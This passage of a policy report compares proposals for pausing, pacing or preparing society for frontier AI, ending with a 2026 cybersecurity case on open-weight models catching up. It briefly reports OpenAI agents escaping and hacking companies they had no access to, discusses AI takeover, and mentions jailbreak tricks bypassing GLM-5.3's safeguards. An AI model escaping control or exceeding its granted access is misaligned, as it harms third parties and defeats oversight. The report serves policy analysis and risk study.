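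The treaty would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is below what developers have already used. People could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is this low so that a secret project that stayed under it would need years to train a large model. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half capacity perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, training a small model with 10²² operations would take about two weeks, while training a large one with 10²⁴ would take about four years.

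Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because these get more capability out of the same computation. The halt could last for decades. Its main aim is to prevent an AI takeover, but they expect it would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and the risk of war.

Lifland takes a position between Amodei's and MIRI's. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have companies resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

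### From an open letter to draft laws

By the middle of 2026, slowing down had considerable support inside the companies building frontier models. On 28 July their employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, all from these companies, including Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that a day later the number had passed 1,200.

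The letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier to sign. OpenAI backed the idea, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for preparing early because companies and governments that wait for a crisis will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

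Congress was slower. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by 4 December. None had become law by then. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

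| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow; makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
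| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, comes closest to Amodei's speed limit. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, in mid-2028 at the earliest. The botnet Amodei fears could appear in 2027. Until the measures take effect, protection would depend largely on whether the Commerce Secretary was willing to use an emergency power to halt a model.

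The White House had also begun to act, despite Trump's opposition to regulation. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Leicht prefers it to a pause because governments could speed development up or slow it down as security and resilience allowed. But unless somebody works out good mechanisms now, policymakers will adopt bad ones later. Amodei's waiting period is specific, but someone would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable, and the evaluators inside each company would have to make sure nobody used one early.

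AI developers also face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic's choice of 14 days, when its chief executive recommends at least 60, fits that description. A law would solve the problem among American companies but not between countries.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. According to Parekh, Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. That is less than the year or two he hopes to gain for alignment, so his plan requires either a longer lead or China's cooperation. He proposes to seek the first through tighter controls on chip exports and the second through talks. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will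 take many years, longer than any plausible American lead, and criticises Amodei's second essay for giving international agreement so little attention.

Supporters of a treaty reply that governments can count chips, but experience with export controls suggests that chips may be hard to track. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through the firm Megaspeed, and Huang said he had been unaware of it. Although a treaty would give inspectors far more access than export controls do, they would still have to find the chips before they could count them.

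Research would be even harder to police, because a better training method can start as one person's idea. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its text as a starting point for a time when world leaders take the danger seriously.

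### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Slowing AI would also delay whatever good it does. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. If he is right, many people would die because of a long delay.

The proposals differ in how much they would restrict or delay AI's benefits. Nonproliferation would barely affect ordinary users, and a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone most benefits by months. A halt could postpone some of them for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that delay. They cite a widespread view among experts that the chance of AI causing human extinction is around 10%, and note that governments already take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and threaten far fewer lives.

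The 10% is a judgement, not a measured frequency. The case for a halt also depends on how much the extra time would reduce the risk. If decades of research taught people little about alignment, the world would have given up the benefits and still face much the same danger when development resumed.

Another question is who would control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He notes that the company calling for restraint was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason to put the controls under public authority rather than do without them. Amodei's second essay partly answers the objection, because it proposes that the government decide which models to block, under a defined procedure, and that states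 be free to pass stricter laws.

Government control has its own dangers, since officials who can block models could use that power to favour friendly companies. Under MIRI's treaty, a council that begins with only the United States and China would oversee most of the world's advanced computing. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some openings for authoritarian rule. They think the danger is greater on the present course, where AI could give a few people the means for mass surveillance and police-state oppression.

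## The case for putting resilience first

Every proposal to slow or stop AI gives somebody the power to decide who may build and use it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect governments that take this power to face serious drawbacks and to lose control of the technology anyway. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should assume dangerous capabilities will spread and put most of their effort into preparing for them.

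They use "normal" to include major technologies, and compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories had to reorganise before they could benefit. But their argument about misuse doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly, as they explain in a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. A criminal can use AI without waiting for a whole industry to adopt it. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well the likely victims have prepared.

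### One chokepoint or many defences

Few countries have nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb needs material such as enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Even so, limiting the spread of these weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI would be harder to contain because it has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, rival states can match the best models within months, and open-weight models are only months behind.

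Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite view, comparing AI chips to uranium. Their comparison works best for training a frontier model. But each new bomb needs more uranium, whereas a trained model costs almost nothing to copy, and the computing needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Chip controls can delay the spread of a capability but probably can't prevent it permanently.

Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect restrictions to become more intrusive. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop. Some seem willing to restrict research itself, since MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into training methods.

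Advocates of putting resilience first also expect more damage when restrictions fail than when resilience does. If the main protection is that few people have capable models, one theft of a model's weights or one cheaper training method exposes every unprepared target at once. Resilience spreads protection across many places, so a gap in one bank's fraud checks doesn't disable another's. Restrictions can also leave everyone relying on the same few models, with the same flaws. In the 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

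Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve the problem either, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, because the harm often depends on context the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. The mail filter and the victim's browser are more likely to stop the attack.

A society can still restrict AI and prepare for it at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that restrictions draw attention away from stronger defences. Climate campaigners have feared the reverse, that adaptation would draw attention away from cutting emissions. In both cases, there is little evidence that one response crowds out the other.

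### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention, and the more of these a measure has, the stronger the justification they want.

Extraordinary interventions tend to be precautionary, restricting people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated. They limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, as when a ban on releasing a model restricts its developer and honest users because a criminal might misuse it. And they bypass normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. On a scale of how extraordinary interventions are, Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary pre-release testing as low and US export controls on chips as modest.

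Amodei's proposed law would be precautionary, but it wouldn't bypass normal lawmaking, because Congress would have to pass it. The question of responsibility is harder. A developer is a third party when a criminal misuses its model, but it is responsible when its own agents escape and hack other firms, as OpenAI's did. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

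They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software as a warning. The government imposed export controls, proposed giving itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example favours their side because encryption mostly protects its users. They also mention dynamite, which terrorists adopted soon after its invention and which led Americans to accept more government surveillance.

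### Worms, bug bounties and fuzzers

The main evidence offered for putting resilience first comes from computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and society responded without restricting access to computers. Software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically and got better at distributing fixes. They also began paying "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws instead of exploiting them.

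Automated bug-finding tools are a closer precedent for AI. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down each path in its code. Both kinds of tool find flaws on a scale no human can match, and for years anyone, including criminals, could download them free.

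Defenders still got more out of bug-finding tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that computer security has already coped with one jump to superhuman bug-finding without extraordinary intervention. AI can add to the defenders' advantage. Schneier (2026) points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that Mozilla found 271 Firefox flaws with Anthropic's Mythos model and fixed them, so attackers can never use those flaws again.

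They admit that these transitions were not "smooth or painless". For a while attackers had a large advantage, and 15-year-olds could take leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Government help with security might have reduced the harm. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and consider company efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing important but not enough.

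The precedent also has a weakness that they don't discuss in the reply. After a fuzzer reports a crash, a skilled person has to turn the flaw into an attack, whereas OpenAI's escaped agents carried out the attacks themselves. By September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had concluded that cyberattack is an urgent risk because agents can attack autonomously, and that AI might plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence. They still think investment could shift it back towards defenders, but this difference makes the history of fuzzers weaker evidence that it will.

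### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make defence easier by changing which technologies people develop first. His programme, "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), would speed up technologies that favour defence without giving central authorities more power. He introduced it in a November 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

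Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, sorts technologies by whether they are naturally more effective at building and protecting than at destroying. An air filter is an easy case because it slows the spread of disease and is useless for infecting anyone. Weapons are much harder to sort, and Buterin is wary of military technology even if it is intended for defence, because its makers can't control which wars it is used in.

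AI that finds software flaws is also hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since attackers can use it too. Buterin expects that if everyone has it, developers will find the flaws before they release their code. The outcome depends on who has it, so supporters of d/acc still have to decide who should get access, as supporters of nonproliferation do.

Buterin has since added some mitigation to the programme. The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that superintelligence might be only about six years away. If so, there would not be time to build all the defences, and the world would also have to slow down the dangerous technology.

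In January 2025 he responded with two proposals. One was to make people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable, along with the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. This would give a laboratory, for example, a strong reason to secure its computers. If liability wasn't enough, he would support a "soft pause", which could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

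To enforce the pause, each industrial AI chip would contain a device that needs new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would be valid for all chips or for none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army. Buterin calls both proposals temporary stopgaps, because within about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer does now.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) considers defence in a much harder case. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

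Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would leave each patient infecting at most about one other person, and the outbreak would stop growing. But the three factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them. Buterin thinks an already powerful AI might be deterred from attacking by a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail, though he doesn't claim that humans would win cleanly.

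*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that the best AIs in the AI 2027 scenario are all allies and would be the ones designing the defences, so they could design them badly. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* adds that an attacker may need to win in only one domain and can break laws that defenders have to obey.

Buterin concedes the main point, that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to be widespread enough that nobody does. This conflicts with nonproliferation, but he is open to slowing AI development. He thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and he favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

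Buterin's more recent work still emphasises defence. In May 2026, according to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, he argued that AI would speed up the use of mathematical proofs that software does what its makers intend. Erdscribe's summary of a restatement of his views from the same year lists AI takeover and attack outpacing defence among the outcomes he wants to avoid.

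### Abilities that surprise their makers

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the "normal technology" essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has read about AI, but asks what happens if it is wrong. He says that AI, unlike cars, may learn to improve itself. In a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan answer, he also argues that even AI's developers don't know its emergent abilities, and that this can justify keeping a product off the market.

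Kapoor and Narayanan had already given a partial answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Cars and social media had effects that nobody predicted, because those effects came from how people used them. "AI psychosis", a harm linked to chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

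This doesn't fully answer Thompson, whose point is about what the technology can do as well as how society uses it. Carmakers didn't foresee suburban sprawl, but they knew how fast their cars could go. An AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Kapoor and Narayanan have since admitted that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

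Surprise is also a problem for resilience. A government that can't predict the next dangerous capability can't write a rule against it, nor can it build a specific defence, which is what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend doing for each risk. They rely on dangers appearing in a mild form first, as part of what they call the "continuity hypothesis". They count the 2026 incidents as support, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. But if Amodei is right that something far worse could follow within a year, a mild first case would give most hospitals little time to prepare.

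### Why governments have not built it

Governments have built much less resilience than the case for it would suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way government works, especially in the United States. Restricting a company may take only an order from the president, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on those who created the risk. Building resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and someone to pass warnings on to thousands of local bodies. The federal government is bad at this because decades of added procedures have made decisions slower and easier to block.

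This explanation is candid, but it weakens their case because they compare restrictions as governments would really carry them out with resilience as a better-run government might carry it out. *The Dual-Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related problem: even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI, small organisations and local governments may not have the tools or staff to use it. Defences have to work everywhere because an attacker can look for the weakest target.

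Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would fail too, and that better policymaking would also help with the next technology. That is a good reason to start building resilience now, but it doesn't show that the defences will be ready in time.

### How much depends on rejecting superintelligence

Kapoor and Narayanan think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. People extend their abilities with tools, including AI, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people working with AI. They accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they doubt that capable systems will gain the power to cause a catastrophe, because they expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

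OpenAI's agents are a problem for this argument because they hacked into companies that nobody had given them access to. Even if superintelligence is a confused idea, AI systems could be dangerous if they can take power that nobody gave them.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are wrong about superintelligence, the case for building resilience still holds, but much of their case against restrictions does not. In their original essay, they say that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, and they sort resilience policies by whether they would still be safe if superintelligence were possible.

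| Kind of policy | Examples | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society generally | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks; technical expertise in government | Still helps |
| Preparing for AI harms | Early warning systems; whistleblower protection; helping defenders adopt AI | Still helps |
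| Spreading AI and its oversight | Open-weight releases; more competition; several regulators | Could make a superintelligence harder to control |

They recommend pursuing the policies in the last row cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. A government could merge its regulators again, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model.

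## The case for using delay to buy time for adaptation

When a dangerous AI capability first appears, only the company that built the model has it, and criminals may get it months or years later. Some researchers would use the time in between to prepare society, and would restrict access mainly to make that time longer.

### Why copying gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows the cost of training frontier models growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. But once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again soon falls sharply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

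Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h(i) is the number of arithmetic operations that an investment of i dollars buys, and f_a is the training method that turns those operations into performance. Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and methods get better. As a result, more people can afford any given level of performance (the "access effect"), and any given budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). The biggest spenders gain from better methods too, so they usually stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

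Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of this reduction ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the top of that range but depends partly on subjective weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the reduction at severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

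Suppose the first model that can help a novice attack a power grid costs $1 billion to train. Each year, the cost of training the best model triples, and the cost of reproducing that capability falls tenfold.

| Years after the first model | Cost of the best model | Cost of copying the grid-attack capability | Organisations and people who can afford a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 5 |
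| 1 | $3 billion | $100 million | 50 |
| 2 | $9 billion | $10 million | 1,000 |
| 3 | $27 billion | $1 million | 20,000 |
| 4 | $81 billion | $100,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | $243 billion | $10,000 | 20 million |

A law on the best models would apply to a handful of developers every year, but a law to keep the grid-attack capability scarce would have to cover 20,000 organisations and people after three years and 20 million after five. The timing depends heavily on how fast the cost of a copy falls. It would take more than ten years to reach $10,000 if it fell threefold a year, but less than three if it fell sixtyfold.

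The same problem affects laws that define risky models by the computation used to train them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A government therefore has to raise its threshold over time if it wants to cover only frontier models, but lower it if it wants to keep a particular capability scarce, because developers need less and less computation to reach that capability.

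Barnett, a MIRI researcher, wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, but he thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Attackers may not need to train their own model. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an external drive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them, the capability can spread long before many people could afford to train a comparable model.

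### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, bases a strategy on these falling costs. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government can track how close companies are to human-level AI, a frontier target, by watching the few largest projects. Stopping anyone from getting a model that helps novices engineer smallpox is a fixed-capability target, and it requires watching a growing number of people.

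Terrorist misuse is mostly a fixed-capability problem, which is why Toner rejects the nonproliferation strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues as a long-term answer. She imagines a world in which building a bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

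Toner would instead plan for the capability to spread. She calls the time from when it first appears at the frontier until it is widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so power companies can overhaul their security, software firms can use the new models to build defensive tools, and governments can plan how to recover from a major attack. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she is not a cybersecurity expert. Pilz and colleagues had already called this interval a "critical period" for building resilience.

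Much of this preparation has little to do with the most advanced AI. In an interview on *The Cognitive Revolution*, Helen Toner said that stopping bioterrorism depends partly on how early the FBI can detect a plot. On cyberattacks, she was less concerned with what the best model could do than with getting usable tools to the people who run water plants and power grids.

The time available for preparation can be written as a subtraction:

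preparation time = earliest date on which attackers can train, download or steal the capability − date on which defenders have a clear warning

Toner proposes moving both dates. Developers could make the first later by holding back the release of dangerous models. She supports the common practice of keeping new frontier models private, with openly available equivalents following months or years later. Researchers could make the second earlier by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, for example through uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon.

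In the invented example, suppose the attackers have $1 million to spend and the defenders get their first warning when the first model appears. The defenders then have three years before the attackers can afford to train their own model. If another developer publishes an equivalent model after one year, the defenders have only that year. Persuading the developer to wait one more year gives them two years, but persuading it to wait five more gives them only three, because the attackers can train their own model by then. Forecasting the capability a year before it exists also adds a year, without restricting anyone.

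People still have to find a forecast convincing enough to act on. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Deep Research that several tests suggested its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner considered this forecast clear enough to say that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

Slowing the frontier companies, unlike slowing the spread of what they have built, postpones the first appearance of a capability, but smaller developers can keep catching up in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues point out that if the leaders put safety ahead of new capabilities, the gap could narrow, leaving them less of an advantage to use for defence. They also expect a long pause to get harder to maintain as more people become able to build the models it is meant to prevent. A pause at the frontier therefore helps adaptation mainly when people already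 know what to prepare for.

### Using the time

Delay doesn't reduce harm from misuse unless somebody uses it. The adaptation cycle that Bernardi and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks. Registering large training runs can show where new capabilities are likely to appear, tests before release can show what a model can do, and incident reports can show what has gone wrong.
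2. Find possible responses and compare them. Researchers would look at how much each costs and how far it gets in the way of useful activity, through modelling or controlled trials.
3. Carry out the best responses and measure the results, so that governments can expand, change or drop them.

The third step can fail even when experts know what to do. Bernardi and colleagues blame poor communication, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination. Some harms also get harder to fix if the response is late. For example, they say mass job losses that lead to social instability would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

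When time is short, the first step a government skips may be measuring whether a defence works. A government with ten years to prepare can test a defence in one city before paying for it everywhere, but a government with one year may have to choose a defence untested and learn during an attack whether it works.

So far there has been little measurement of any kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls resilience efforts uneven and largely untested. Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature because organisations needed them before AI. Others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are still at an early stage. For most measures, the report finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against AI risks.

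Protecting one part of society may also achieve little if another part fails. According to the report, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

Funding is small too, partly because the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single organisation has much reason to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million, and a resilience fund set up by Microsoft and OpenAI has $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes the pledge covers. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

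By August, the advice had become more urgent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) called for work "in the coming months" on the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model, so that defenders would be ready for the next generation of attacks.

### Measuring whether a society is ready

To slow the spread of AI until society is ready, governments need a way to tell when it is ready. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, an early attempt at this, groups indicators under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means of responding immediately after harm occurs, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists or screening orders for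 synthetic DNA.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The results were hard to interpret. Australia ranked in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Some indicators were also very indirect. The team used the number of Australian software developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals.

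The trial found possible weaknesses, including medical stockpiles and the screening of chemical and biological purchases. But it couldn't show whether Australia was resilient enough, because the framework had no ideal level and no results from other countries to compare against. Gandhi and colleagues also left out loss of control over AI, because researchers had not yet defined it well enough to assess how prepared a society is for it.

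A government could use a framework like this to decide what to fix first, but not yet to decide when to release a dangerous model. Without an agreed standard of readiness, developers can say that society has adapted enough, while opponents of release can always ask for more time.

### What the other camps already accept

Many people who put mitigation first already want something close to Toner's strategy. She says that when she questions advocates of nonproliferation, they often turn out to favour delaying open releases by a year or two, so that defenders can adapt before attackers get the new capabilities. Many of them expect AI to advance so fast that restrictions would matter only for a short time. Toner suspects that they talk about terrorists partly because AI takeover sounds less respectable, and that talking about terrorists makes them seem to want permanent controls on everyone.

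Buterin's "soft pause" would buy time to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan are warier of restrictions, but they recommend early warning systems and help for defenders, among other policies. Leicht's version of pacing ties the speed of AI development to security and resilience, which is close to Toner's view.

They still disagree about what should happen when the buffer ends. Toner expects the capability to spread and wants society to be ready for it. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep withholding it from terrorists. Barnett would restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, to try to stop the cost of copying from falling. Enforcement would be easier because few researchers can currently advance the frontier, but the restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

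Toner supports limited delays, but gives no rule for when a government should extend one if society isn't ready in time. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of a capability that strongly favours attackers, even though this is difficult, and should prepare the means to do so in advance.

### Where buying time may not work

Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail. If several new kinds of attack arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis, she would be pessimistic about society's chances of coping. Even a single threat could leave too little time to adapt. For example, someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and delaying the next release wouldn't affect them.

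Defenders are also likely to be slower than attackers. In the interview, Toner contrasted a teenager who can use a new model almost at once with the thousands of infrastructure operators who would have to go through very old code. She expects a dangerous transition even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers. Whether the buffer is long enough therefore depends on how far open models lag behind the frontier and how quickly the slowest important organisations can change.

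Toner applies her argument only to misuse, not to AI takeover. Societies have long experience with new technologies that give dangerous people more powerful tools, but none with machines more capable than people. The buffer is useful against misuse because the first company to have a capability is usually much less likely to attack anyone than the people who get it later. It may not help if the model itself is the danger, because the harm could begin with the first copy, before the capability has spread.

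For that kind of risk, Toner is more open to mitigation. She thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build the huge computing clusters that frontier models need. She also sees some promise in chips with built-in monitoring, which could help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on advanced AI.

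## Whether the delay is long enough, tested in computer security

Toner's adaptation buffer had a large practical test in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without human help. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company kept the model off the market and offered it for defensive use through a programme called Project Glasswing. By the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model with similar abilities. The months in between were the buffer, and unusually detailed records exist of how defenders used them.

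### A head start of less than five months

Glasswing began with 12 large companies. OpenLink Software lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the programme found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in its first month and later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries.

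Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Glasswing as a head start for trusted defenders before criminals had comparable models. Their September post for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reports that such models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

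Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack web browsers in an isolated test, and met no refusals either.

The head start lasted less than five months, which is shorter than the usual estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch AI's estimate for October 2026 was six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Most of the difference comes from the date at which the lag is measured. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Those two models were six or seven months old in October, but only four or five months old when GLM-5.3 came out. Defenders should plan around the shorter figure, because attackers can use a model from the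 day it is released.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* avoids this problem by comparing release dates. It estimates that GLM-5.3's predecessor, released in June, was four to seven months behind the frontier, whereas leading open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025. The institute calls this gap "preparation time" for defenders, which is the same idea as Toner's.

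GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview, which scores 165 on Epoch's index, though Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. In practice the two were close. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Epoch AI had earlier judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks, so this buffer should, if anything, have been longer than most.

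Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That would be true if the restriction had been meant to keep the capability scarce. If it was meant as a buffer for defenders, it matters more how much they repaired before other models caught up.

### How many flaws got fixed

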